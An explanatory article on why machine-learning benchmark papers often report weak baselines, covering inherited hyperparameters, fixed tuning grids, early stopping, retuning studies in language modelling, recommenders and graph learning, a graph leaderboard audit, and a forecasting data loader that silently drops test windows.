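# Reproducing baselines in machine-learning benchmark papers: shared training scripts, hyperparameter grids and early stopping

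## How a benchmark paper gets its baseline numbers

A benchmark is one or more public datasets with an agreed task and scoring method. To compare methods, researchers train a model with their new method and report its score in a table next to the scores of older methods. These older methods are called baselines, and researchers either train them themselves or cite their published scores. The headline result is usually the gap between the new method and the best baseline, and training that baseline poorly makes the gap larger.

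Training a baseline well takes work because someone has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that stay constant during a training run, such as the learning rate or the batch size. These choices can affect results more than the difference between two methods does. Several times since 2017, researchers have carefully tuned an old baseline and found that it matched or beat the methods that had supposedly overtaken it.

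### Copying, rerunning and rewriting

Authors get a baseline's number by copying it from an earlier paper, rerunning the baseline's official code, or reimplementing the method from its description.

Copying a published number avoids rerunning the baseline, but the number still depends on how well the first person to run it tuned it. Copying is safe only if both papers used the same data, the same split into training and test examples, and the same score. The Netflix Prize, a film-rating contest that ended in 2009, had its own split, which held back each user's latest ratings for testing. Later papers often split the same ratings at random, which makes prediction easier, and Rendle, Zhang and Koren warn in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) that scores from the two splits are not comparable. A copied number may also come from a paper proposing a competing method, as the published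 score for one standard baseline did on MovieLens 10M, another benchmark of film ratings.

Rerunning released code keeps the implementation fixed and lets authors train the old and new methods on identical data. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. But in an older count that they cite, Collberg and Proebsting got the code of only 48.3% of 601 computer-science papers to run. Code that runs may also not be the code behind the published number. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited articles and logged every problem. Three times they could not tell which version of the code had produced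 the results, and once the hyperparameters online differed from those in the experiment.

A less obvious problem with rerunning a baseline is that the old settings come with the code. An inherited setting is a hyperparameter value that authors copy from an earlier paper or repository without new tuning. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) describe a case from multi-label prediction, where a model assigns several labels to one item. Researchers applied a method to a new task with its original hyperparameters, and later papers used that version as a baseline. When the original method was properly tuned for the new task, it performed as well as any of the later methods.

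A team that reimplements a method keeps only its published description from the original. The team can then run every method in the same framework, with the same data loading and evaluation. But descriptions leave a lot out. In the log that Gundersen and colleagues kept, the most common problem was an ambiguous description of the implementation, which occurred 12 times, and parameters were missing six times. With at most 40 hours of work per article, they reproduced at least part of the results for six of the seven articles that came with code and data, and for five of the fifteen that came with data alone. Those are tiny samples, but the difference is large. They also cite work by Belz and colleagues on language processing, in which repeated experiments came out worse than the original more often than better. If that holds for baselines generally, a repeated baseline starts at a disadvantage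 even before any tuning.

### Inside a training script

A training script is the code and settings used to train a model, and authors usually take it from a public repository. One widely used script trains the graph convolutional network, which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). The network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations.

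The script first loads the data in three parts. The model learns from the training set. The validation set, 500 examples here, is held-out data for choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints, a checkpoint being the model's weights as saved at one point in training. The test set, 1,000 examples here, gives the reported score and should play no part in any choice. Training then runs under a handful of settings:

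| Setting | What it controls | Value in this script |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The starting point of the random number generator, and so the model's initial weights | 123 |
| Learning rate | The size of the step by which training changes the weights | 0.01 |
| Batch size | The number of examples the model processes before each step | The whole graph at once |
| Weight decay | The strength of a penalty on large weights | 0.0005 |
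| Epoch cap | The maximum number of passes over the training data | 200 |
| Patience | The number of epochs without improvement before training ends | 10 |

After each epoch, or pass over the training data, the script measures the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, on the validation set. If the loss has not fallen for ten epochs in a row, the script stops training and keeps the best checkpoint so far. This is called early stopping. The alternative, post-hoc checkpoint selection, is to train to the epoch cap and then choose the best checkpoint using held-out data.

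Authors often don't report how they decided when to stop training. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) examined papers on neural systems that recommend films, music or articles, and found that they seldom mentioned the number of epochs or the stopping rule. The released code showed that some authors had used the test data to choose the number of epochs. This inflates the new method's score, so a baseline trained without that advantage looks worse by comparison.

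The settings also depend on one another. In the experience of Rendle and colleagues, a smaller learning rate gives a better model but needs more epochs, so they capped training at 128 epochs and searched for the best learning rate within that limit. An epoch cap that suits a fast-learning method can therefore stop a slower one too early. Kipf and Welling tuned three hyperparameters on one citation dataset, Cora, and reused the values on two others. This was a reasonable way to save effort, but anyone who runs the script on a fourth dataset without retuning is using settings tuned for Cora.

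### Why authors fix the grid

Most authors try only a grid, a fixed list of hyperparameter values, often taken from an earlier paper. The most obvious reason is that tuning takes a lot of computing time. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, considered a grid of five values for each of six hyperparameters, which would take 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, training runs for a single model (they print 6<sup>5</sup>, "nearly 8000", with the two numbers swapped). Their automatic tuner needed about 1,500 runs. The study of recommender systems by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues involved training 41,000 models and took 253 days of computing time, even though its datasets were small by the standards of the field.

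*Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, published by Bouthillier and Varoquaux in 2020, covers two of the main machine-learning conferences. Authors typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs. A full grid of three values for each of four hyperparameters would take 81. According to *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, which quotes the same survey, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers tuned their hyperparameters, nearly all by hand, grid search or random search. Most authors also reported tuning their baselines, of which they typically had about four. But they could truthfully report this after using forty runs for the new method and only four for each baseline.

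The other reasons are comparability and convention. If every paper uses the same grid, readers can compare results across papers. Giving all methods the same list also looks even-handed, though it may not be. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, divides hyperparameters into three classes. Scientific hyperparameters are the ones whose effect the experimenter wants to measure, which in a benchmark paper is the choice of method. Nuisance hyperparameters must be tuned separately for each method to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay constant, and each one adds a caveat to the conclusion. Google accepts fixing a setting when tuning it would be a bigger burden than the caveat, but advises against fixing the learning rate, because its best value tends to shift whenever anything else changes. The range of good learning rates can differ by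 several orders of magnitude between two common optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes.

Suppose a paper tries learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 for every method. The new method does best at 0.003, but the baseline would do best at 0.03. Each method gets three tries, but the grid contains a good value only for the new one. If a method's best result comes at the edge of the grid, the search should be widened. Another remedy is to give each method the same tuning budget, measured in configurations or compute, and let the values differ between methods.

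### The same number again, or a fair comparison?

When researchers call a result reproducible, they may mean that the code gives the same number again or that the comparison holds up. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 on scientific rigour in machine learning and sorted them into eight topics, all of which had been called reproducibility or something similar. The largest group, 19.8% of the papers, mainly dealt with model selection, or how to decide reliably which of two or more models is better. Another 16.8% mainly dealt with whether a different team can obtain the results with the original code and data, and 15.8% with what Raff and colleagues call replicability, where a different team uses its own code or data.

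A successful rerun is little evidence that model selection was done well. If the original authors gave their baseline a bad learning rate, the released script contains that learning rate, and anyone who runs it will get the same low score. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that reproducibility may be "strictly achievable but meaningless" when the setup is wrong. Their example is metric learning, where models learn to judge how similar two items are. Authors in that field had changed the optimizer and added new layers along with the idea they were testing, then credited the whole gain to the idea. Conversely, a careful comparison becomes impossible to repeat once its code is lost.

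Coakley and colleagues estimate that the reproducible share of AI papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They did not test the papers directly, but inferred the shares from how many papers share code and data, using the success rates from the 22 articles above. Even if the estimate is accurate, it concerns whether other people would reach the same conclusions by following the original documentation, so a baseline with bad settings can still count as reproducible if those settings are documented.

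### What happened when people retuned

Complaints about weak baselines are older than deep learning. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2009 that reported improvements in document search "don't add up". Between 2017 and 2019, several groups measured the problem by retuning the baselines.

Melis and colleagues retuned three kinds of language model, which predict the next word or character of a text. One was the LSTM, a recurrent neural network from 1997. The other two were newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a network found by automated search. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus, the published scores were 65.4 for the highway network and 62.4 for NAS, against 69.0 for the best earlier LSTM of comparable size. After tuning, an LSTM with 24 million parameters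 reached 58.3, while the highway network reached 62.2 and a NAS model of the same size as the LSTM reached 59.7. Melis and colleagues regard a gap of 1.0 as statistically robust, so the LSTM now ranked first instead of last.

Their explanation is that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it hard, which is "nearly unavoidable" while developing a model. They could not rule out that their own setup favoured LSTMs. The effect of inherited settings was clearer on a second corpus, Wikitext-2, where earlier researchers had used settings from the Penn Treebank. A single-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with those settings and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2.

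Rendle and colleagues retuned matrix factorization on MovieLens 10M. This method describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists. It is scored by root-mean-square error, where lower is better. For the Bayesian version, earlier papers reported an error of 0.8197, among the worst results on the benchmark. With a larger model and a careful setup, Rendle and colleagues got 0.7633, about the same as the best published result by any method, 0.7634. Adding the date of each rating and users' viewing histories, ideas known since the Netflix Prize, reduced the error to 0.7485.

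The old table contained a clue to the problem, because it listed one method twice under different names, with errors of 0.8256 and 0.803. That difference of 0.0226 is larger than the whole improvement among new methods from 2013 (0.7815) to 2017 (0.7634). Statistical significance tests did not reveal the problem because they measure variation within one setup, not the quality of the setup. Rendle and colleagues point out that the newer methods might also improve with better tuning, so their result undermines the published ranking without establishing a new one.

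Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommenders from major conferences and could reproduce seven. They tuned simple baselines, mostly nearest-neighbour methods that recommend items similar to those a user already liked, trying 35 configurations for each. They ran the neural systems with the settings that the original papers had reported as best for the same datasets. Six of the seven neural systems often lost to these baselines. One of the six was MCRec, whose original paper had taken the hyperparameters of two baselines from an earlier paper. On a small MovieLens dataset, 30.8% of MCRec's top ten recommendations were correct, against 33.3% for a tuned nearest-neighbour method. The seventh system, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20% but did not always beat a well-tuned linear model. A follow-up by Ferrari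 Dacrema and colleagues covered 12 reproducible systems, and simple methods could outperform 11 of them.

Authors can report weak baselines without bad faith, because they know their own method best and so tend to tune it best. In the experiment behind *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), 31 people tuned the same model, and those with more experience got clearly better results while using fewer resources on average. Rendle and colleagues searched only eight combinations of learning rate and regularization for the non-Bayesian version of their baseline, but they chose the eight from experience with the Netflix Prize. Incentives also favor tuning the new method, since a good score from an old one is hard to publish. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2019) discusses a complaint about a research culture that "emphasizes wins".

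Under-tuning can also be deliberate, and Leech and co-authors list it among questionable practices in machine learning. An outsider can rarely tell whether it was deliberate, because a low number in a results table looks the same either way. In most of the papers that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues investigated, the authors also hadn't given enough information about how they tuned the baselines.

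## Graph neural networks: baselines reported below their known scores

Graph learning is machine learning on data made up of nodes and the edges between them, such as atoms and chemical bonds or people and their messages. Most models are either message-passing networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, or graph transformers, in which each node can use the numbers of all the other nodes at once.

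Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), a message-passing network, is still a standard baseline ten years after its release. Many papers have therefore published scores for it on the same datasets, as they have for other old methods. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used this overlap to find out how often a paper reports a baseline below a score that someone else had already obtained.

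### How the audit works

Ritzert started from a few well-known papers, followed their citations in both directions, and kept peer-reviewed papers whose source files were on the preprint server arXiv. Language models screened the abstracts, found the results tables and copied the numbers. By 15 October 2026 the collection held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. The copying is reliable, since when six language models read the same ten papers, their numbers disagreed in only 30 of 16,298 pairwise comparisons, excluding one dataset with mixed units.

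Ritzert then compares each result with the best score another paper had already published for the same method on the same dataset. Methods are matched by name, so "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" all count as GCN. If the earlier score is significantly better, Ritzert calls the newer result stale.

Ritzert's criterion for "significantly" depended on what the two papers reported. If both gave a standard deviation, Ritzert applied Welch's t-test at the 5% level, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the spread between runs would explain. If only one did, Ritzert treated the other paper's number as exact and checked whether it fell outside the 95% confidence interval. If neither did, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. The test also requires the number of training runs behind each average, which Ritzert assumed to be four where it was missing.

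By this standard, 67.1% of the papers contained at least one stale result. Of all comparable results, 16.8% had a significantly better earlier score, and 24.8% had a better one if later papers count too. The problem was much worse on some datasets. On Amazon-ratings, a graph of products, 45% of the results tables contained a baseline far below its known score.

To measure how much this matters, Ritzert calculated what share of the distance to the top score the better value would close:

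share closed = |reported score − best known score| / |reported score − top score of any method|

Suppose a paper lists a baseline at 70% accuracy, another paper got 76% from the same baseline, and the best method of any kind reaches 80%. The higher baseline score closes 60% of the gap between the listed score and the best method. In 38.5% of cases, the higher score closed at least half of the gap. Ritzert appears to have computed this figure over stale results only. If so, these serious cases make up roughly 6% to 10% of all comparable results, depending on whether later scores count.

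### Luck, protocols and names

The weakest part of the audit is the comparison with the best earlier score, because the best of many noisy scores is usually lucky. If ten groups trained a GCN equally well, their scores would differ only by chance. An equally careful eleventh group would score significantly below any particular one of them 2.5% of the time, but significantly below the best of the ten about 14% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores with the same known spread. That is uncomfortably close to the 16.8% in the audit, and Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons.

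The 67.1% figure is even more sensitive to chance. The average paper in the collection contributed 31 results. With 31 independent comparisons and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% each, 54% of papers would have at least one stale result by chance alone. That estimate is too high, because real tables contain fewer comparable results and those are not independent. Still, one stale result in a large table is weak evidence of a badly tuned baseline.

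The results also depend on the rules for missing information. About one paper in five gives no standard deviations, and between two such papers a difference of a tenth of a point counts as significant. Ritzert defends the assumption of four runs as conservative, since a higher true number would make more differences significant. The assumption is conservative only if authors rarely use fewer than four. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) averaged three runs in some of the experiments for *Position*, their critique of the field's benchmarks.

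The best published score may also be wrong. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) found that the inventors of GIN, a popular network, had reported accuracy on the validation set. That accuracy tends to be too high because they had also used the set to choose the settings. For two other networks, the papers left unclear which set the scores came from. Once an inflated score is published, correctly measured scores for the same method look too low by comparison.

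Ritzert acknowledges that the collection may mix results from different evaluation protocols, despite checks on the metric and on outliers. Shared names cause similar trouble. When Platonov and co-authors introduced Amazon-ratings and related datasets in 2023, they strengthened the baselines by adding a small neural network after each message-passing step. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues removed this and a few other additions, and the GCN's score on Amazon-ratings fell from 48.70 to 44.30. On another of the datasets, Roman-empire, it fell from 73.69 to 44.41. Both versions go by the name GCN, so some of the "stale" scores on Amazon-ratings may simply belong to a plainer model. (The plainer model ran with hyperparameters meant for the stronger one, so part of the drop may itself come from inherited settings.)

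Missing results cause an error in the opposite direction. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the results the pipeline extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of those it should have found. Some stale baselines must have gone undetected because the better score was missing from the collection.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the audit shows that published scores for the same named baseline often disagree, sometimes by enough to change how good a new method appears. It cannot show why, because an author may have copied an old number, trained the baseline badly or used a different split. To find out whether tuning is the cause, someone has to retrain the baselines under a single protocol.

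### Retuning the Long Range Graph Benchmark

Vijay Prakash Dwivedi and co-authors released five datasets in *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (2022) to test whether models can use information from distant nodes. Message passing moves information one edge per layer, so it should struggle with distant nodes, while a transformer connects them directly. As expected, graph transformers scored well above message-passing networks in the original results. Later papers often reused the benchmark's code and copied its scores for message-passing networks.

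Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, retrained three of those networks, GCN, GINE and GatedGCN, along with a graph transformer called GPS. (This is the same Ritzert, so the audit and the retuning study are not fully independent.) They kept to the benchmark's limit of 500,000 parameters and searched five hyperparameters:

| Hyperparameter | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Dropout, the share of values that training randomly switches off | 0, 0.1, 0.2 |
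| Number of layers | 6, 8, 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0001 |
| Layers in the prediction head, the last part of the model, which produces the answer | 1, 2, 3 |
| Extra inputs describing a node's place in the graph | None, or one of two kinds |

They started from a default configuration, changed one hyperparameter at a time, and finally tried the best values together. This took about a dozen runs for each model and dataset, compared with 243 for a full grid. GPS took two more runs for its two extra settings. On the two largest datasets, they searched slightly less. They chose the configuration with the best validation score and averaged its test score over four new runs.

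Even this modest search changed the results a lot. In the table, "before" is the published score and "after" is the score from Tönshoff and colleagues. The peptide datasets contain short chains of amino acids, and the image datasets contain pictures cut into regions.

| Dataset and measure | | GCN | GINE | GatedGCN | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func, average precision (higher is better) | Before | 0.5930 | 0.5498 | 0.6069 | 0.6535 |
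| | After | 0.6860 | 0.6621 | 0.6765 | 0.6534 |
| Peptides-struct, mean absolute error (lower is better) | Before | 0.3496 | 0.3547 | 0.3357 | 0.2500 |
| | After | 0.2460 | 0.2473 | 0.2477 | 0.2509 |
| PascalVOC-SP, F1 score (higher is better) | Before | 0.1268 | 0.1265 | 0.2873 | 0.3748 |
| | After | 0.2078 | 0.2718 | 0.3880 | 0.4440 |
| COCO-SP, F1 score (higher is better) | Before | 0.0841 | 0.1339 | 0.2641 | 0.3412 |
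| | After | 0.1338 | 0.2125 | 0.2922 | 0.3884 |

On both peptide datasets, all three message-passing networks overtook GPS. The GCN's error on Peptides-struct fell by 30%, from 0.3496 to 0.2460, which was about the level of the best published method at the time. The standard deviations of the two results were 0.0013 and 0.0007, so the drop is too large to be due to chance.

Results on the image datasets show why it was important to retune GPS as well as the baselines. On PascalVOC-SP, retuning raised the GPS score from 0.3748 to 0.4440, which kept it ahead of the retuned GatedGCN at 0.3880. If only the baselines had been retuned, GatedGCN would have beaten the old GPS score, and message passing would have appeared to catch up there too.

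On the peptide datasets, most of the gain came from the prediction head. Dwivedi and co-authors had used a single linear layer for every model, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Tönshoff and colleagues kept the old configurations and changed only this layer, replacing it with a two-layer network. On Peptides-struct, this closed almost the whole gap between message passing and transformers, while GPS scored about the same with either head, so the linear head had lowered the scores of only the message-passing networks. Their explanation is that the target depends non-linearly on the whole molecule. A transformer can model this dependence in its ordinary layers, because each layer sees the whole graph, but a message-passing network needs the head to do it.

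On the image datasets, the baselines lacked feature normalization, which puts all input numbers on a similar scale. Normalization is routine in computer vision, but only one earlier paper had used it on these datasets. Adding it accounted for at least half of the improvement on PascalVOC-SP for GPS, GCN and GINE.

Tönshoff and colleagues also made changes outside their hyperparameter search. They used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate that rises at first and then gradually falls, turned off weight decay, and made the batches slightly larger. They also rewrote the GCN so that its skip connections, which are shortcuts for a layer's input, bypassed the whole layer. The new scores therefore come from a better training script as well as better hyperparameters, but the experiments on the head and on normalization did not include these extra changes.

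The fifth dataset, PCQM-Contact, had an error in its scoring code. The task is to predict which atoms in a molecule are close together in space, and the score depends on how high the model ranks a correct atom among all candidates. An atom can have several correct partners. According to the paper, the other correct partners were removed before ranking, but the code left them in. Removing them raised the scores by about two points (for example, from 0.3424 to 0.3631 for the GCN) without changing the predictions. Tönshoff and colleagues also removed the meaningless option of pairing an atom with itself, which added another nine or ten points and moved GPS from second place to first. An audit that mixed scores from these versions would mistake differences in scoring for poorly trained baselines.

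Later methods have reported lower errors on Peptides-struct. The community-run table in OpenCodePapers' *graph regression on peptides struct* lists an error of 0.2421 for GCN+, an improved GCN from February 2025, and 0.2393 for an attention-based method. It also lists 0.2432 for a method with no graph network, which feeds standard chemical descriptors of the molecule to decision trees. This casts doubt on whether a good score on this dataset requires long-range reasoning. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, regard benchmark scores as too weak a test of that ability and propose directly measuring how far apart interacting nodes are.

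A similar correction followed in node classification. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) re-evaluated GCN and two other old networks in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* and concluded that poor hyperparameters may have exaggerated the lead of graph transformers. In Ritzert's collection, message-passing networks now have the top score on 47.2% of datasets and graph transformers on 39.1%.

### Graph classification since 2019

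Errica and colleagues had found similar problems in graph classification, where a model assigns a label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. They retrained five networks on nine datasets, which took more than 47,000 training runs. Each network had a grid of 32 to 72 configurations, always including the values that earlier authors had used. They divided each dataset into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, choosing the hyperparameters each time using only the other nine. The patience was 500 epochs, or 1,000 in one case, so early stopping was unlikely to cut off a network that was improving slowly.

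They also trained simple baselines that ignored the edges. On three of the four chemical datasets, none of the five networks beat them:

| Dataset | Baseline without edges | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|
| D&D | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| PROTEINS | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| ENZYMES | 65.2% | 59.6% |
| NCI1 | 69.8% | 80.0% |

The first three gaps are about the size of the standard deviations or smaller, so the simple baselines were not clearly better. But a paper that left out these baselines could have presented any of the networks as evidence that graph structure helps, when on these datasets it apparently did not. Seven years later, many tables have the same weakness. According to Ritzert, in 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, an old node-classification dataset, every graph method scores below the best published result for a plain neural network without edges. Luck inflates this figure too,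 because the comparison uses the best published result.

ENZYMES also shows that reported baselines can get worse over time. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues plotted the accuracies reported on it over twelve years. An older method without neural networks reached about 52%, and early message-passing networks often exceeded 60%. Some papers from 2023 and 2024 reported less than 30% for similar networks, less than half the accuracy Errica and colleagues got without using the edges.

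Part of the drop comes from a change of protocol, since newer papers often use repeated random splits, which give noisier results. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to poor hyperparameters. One 2024 paper capped training at 100 epochs, which they consider too short for such a small dataset, while Errica and colleagues had allowed at least 1,000. A small dataset needs more epochs because each one contains only a few training steps. The 2024 paper applied the same cap to every method, so its table was internally consistent, but a gain over an undertrained network may disappear once that network finishes training.

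### Leaderboards can help, or preserve old scores

A public leaderboard makes it harder to overlook a baseline's best score. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) has one for each dataset, listing test and validation scores, the number of parameters, the hardware, and links to the paper and code. Ritzert found a lower share of papers with stale baselines on OGB datasets and credits the leaderboard. That explanation is plausible, but OGB also provides fixed splits and scoring code, so there are fewer incompatible results that could distort the audit. The share was also lower for the Long Range Graph Benchmark, probably because it is newer and has fewer earlier scores for a baseline to fall short of.

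The parameter counts on OGB leaderboards are useful as well. On one leaderboard, the top entry, from March 2026, scores 0.8476 with 993 million parameters, while the runner-up, from 2024, scores 0.8475 with 5.9 million. A paper that quoted only the scores would leave out this 168-fold difference in parameters.

But leaderboards can also keep bad baselines in circulation. PCQM4Mv2 is a large dataset for predicting an electronic property of molecules. For years, papers on graph transformers copied their message-passing baselines from the leaderboard of a 2021 OGB competition, where GINE had an error of 0.1195. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues retrained GINE and got 0.0913, or 0.0898 with extra inputs describing each atom's place in the molecule. The errors of the five transformers in their table range from 0.0832 to 0.0910. The best transformer's error is 30% below GINE's leaderboard error,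 but only 7% below GINE's best retrained error.

The search covered 18 combinations of learning rate, dropout and weight decay, and took less than 200 hours on one H100 graphics processor. They chose among these by testing on 10,000 molecules set aside from the training data, because papers report their scores on the official validation set. Most of their work went into the model, though. The new GINE has 22.7 million parameters instead of 3.8 million, and its layers follow current practice for transformers. Its size makes the comparison with transformers of 17 to 49 million parameters fairer, but it also means that the gain doesn't come only from hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The best learning rate was the highest of the three they tried, so a wider grid might have lowered the error further. They note that the transformers might also improve with more tuning.

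### GraphBench's tuning rules

*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 38 datasets, supplies a tuning procedure along with the data, splits and scoring code because a leaderboard only records what people have tried. Several of the team, including Bechler-Speicher, also wrote the 2025 critique.

The procedure uses an automatic tuner, SMAC3, with 60 trials per search. The tuner predicts from earlier trials which configurations are promising and tries those next. To save time, it trains many configurations for as few as 1,000 steps and continues only the best to 100,000. Every model has the same search ranges:

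| Hyperparameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Weight decay | 0.00000001 to 0.1 |
| Warm-up, the steps over which the learning rate rises to its full value | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Dropout | 0 to 0.5 |
| Number of layers | 4 to 10 |
| Width of each layer | 256, 384 or 512 |

These ranges are far wider than a typical hand-made grid, and the results suggest they need to be. For GatedGCN+ alone, the chosen learning rate varied from 0.000027 to 0.042 across tasks, a factor of about 1,500. A comparison at one fixed learning rate would be risky here.

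Some of that variation is probably noise from the search. Configurations identical to the last digit won for different models and on different tasks, which suggests that many winners were among the tuner's initial guesses and that 60 trials were too few to improve on them. The short trials could also bias the search. If the learning rate rises evenly over 20,000 steps, it has reached only a twentieth of its full value after 1,000 steps, and the configuration may look worse than it is. The tuner reduces this risk by starting some configurations with longer trials.

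The larger problem is that the full search takes so much compute that Stoll and colleagues could run it only for their datasets on SAT solvers, programs that look for solutions to logical formulas. The other baselines ran with fixed settings, and some of those results are hard to interpret. In one task, a model predicts the size of the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them. On one set of small graphs, the graph transformer had an average error of 4.112, against 0.491 for GIN. Stoll and colleagues suspect that the transformer is hard to train on this task. But both models used a learning rate of 0.001 and a patience of 100 epochs, and a learning rate that suited only GIN could produce the same gap. GIN+, an improved version of GIN, reached 0.021, but it used a different optimizer, a smaller batch size and a warm-up that GIN did not have, so readers can't tell from the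 table how much of its advantage comes from the model.

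## Time-series forecasting: a reused script that drops test data

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the hourly load on a power grid. In long-term forecasting, a model reads a fixed number of past values (the input length) and predicts a fixed number of future ones (the horizon), usually between 96 and 720. Papers mostly report the mean squared error (MSE), where lower is better.

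Many of these papers use training code that goes back to the repository Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) released with *Informer*, a transformer designed to save time and memory on long sequences. According to *It's TIME* (2026), which proposes a new benchmark, early deep-learning papers on forecasting had each used their own selection of four to six datasets and their own way of testing. Informer and its successor Autoformer gave the field its first standard test for long horizons, and the test spread quickly because it was easy to use and not too large.

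The same data-loading code then appeared in the repositories of FEDformer and DLinear, both from 2022, and PatchTST, from 2023. It also reached the Time Series Library (TSLib), which *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) calls one of the most popular repositories for time-series analysis. The code for *To See Far, Look Close*, a forecasting paper from January 2026, is a modified version of TSLib. By March 2025, GitHub users had made 1,193 copies of the Informer repository, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Most of those copies probably never led to a paper, but the count also leaves out anyone who copied the code from a later repository.

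### What came with the code

Informer's script has a default for every setting, which users can override on the command line:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Input length | 96 |
| Horizon | 24 |
| Batch size | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 |
| Epoch cap | 6 |
| Patience | 3 |
| Training runs per result | 2 |

The data splits came with the code too. Informer's own datasets, called ETT, record the load and oil temperature of power-grid equipment, either hourly or every 15 minutes. The script uses 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. For the other standard datasets, the usual split is 70%, 10% and 20%, as the forecasting-software company Nixtla documents. Each hourly ETT file contains 17,420 hours, but the split covers only twenty 30-day months, or 14,400 hours, so about 17% of the file is unused.

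Later papers changed some of these settings and kept others. *STeP-TS* (October 2026) trains for 30 epochs on most datasets and searches input lengths from 520 to 720, but still fixes the batch size at 32.

The input length has probably distorted comparisons the most. The inventors of DLinear, a simple linear model, had reported that it underfits with inputs shorter than 336. A 2023 paper on the model TimesNet still gave every model an input length of 96, to be fair. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) compared DLinear's published scores on Weather, a standard dataset, at horizon 96. Papers with uniform settings reported an MSE of about 0.196, while papers that tuned the settings, including the input length, reported 0.176.

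Abdelmalak, Choi and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* that failing to tune the input length for each task can reverse rankings, especially between models that forecast each variable separately and models that combine them. With tuning, models that forecast each variable separately, such as PatchTST, performed best. Abdelmalak and colleagues attribute much of that lead to the benchmark datasets, whose variables are only weakly correlated, so a model gains little by combining them.

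### The missing test windows

A forecasting script cuts the test period into overlapping windows, each starting one time step after the previous one, and processes them in batches. If the number of windows is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete. Informer's data loader discarded that batch, using an option called "drop last".

During training this does little harm, because the script shuffles the windows and leaves out different ones in each epoch. But the loader also discarded the last batch of the test data, which it did not shuffle. The lost windows were therefore always the latest ones, and their number depended on the batch size:

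windows = length of test period − horizon + 1

windows dropped = remainder of (windows ÷ batch size)

The test period of ETTh2, one of the hourly ETT datasets, has 2,880 hours, which gives 2,785 windows at horizon 96. A batch size of 32 makes 87 full batches and drops one window. A batch size of 512 makes five full batches and drops 225 windows, or about 8% of the test data. Two papers could therefore use the same dataset, split and script but report scores on different test data because their batch sizes differ.

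Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, a forecasting benchmark, measured the effect on ETTh2. Their example uses a horizon of 336, which leaves 2,545 windows. The table gives the MSE of three models with "drop last" switched on, along with the number of windows lost according to the formula above:

| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
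| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

Every model looks better as the batch size grows. From a batch size of 1 to 512, PatchTST's error falls by 17%, DLinear's by 13% and FEDformer's by 9%. The ranking also changes, with FEDformer best at batch sizes of 1 and 32 and PatchTST best from 64 upwards.

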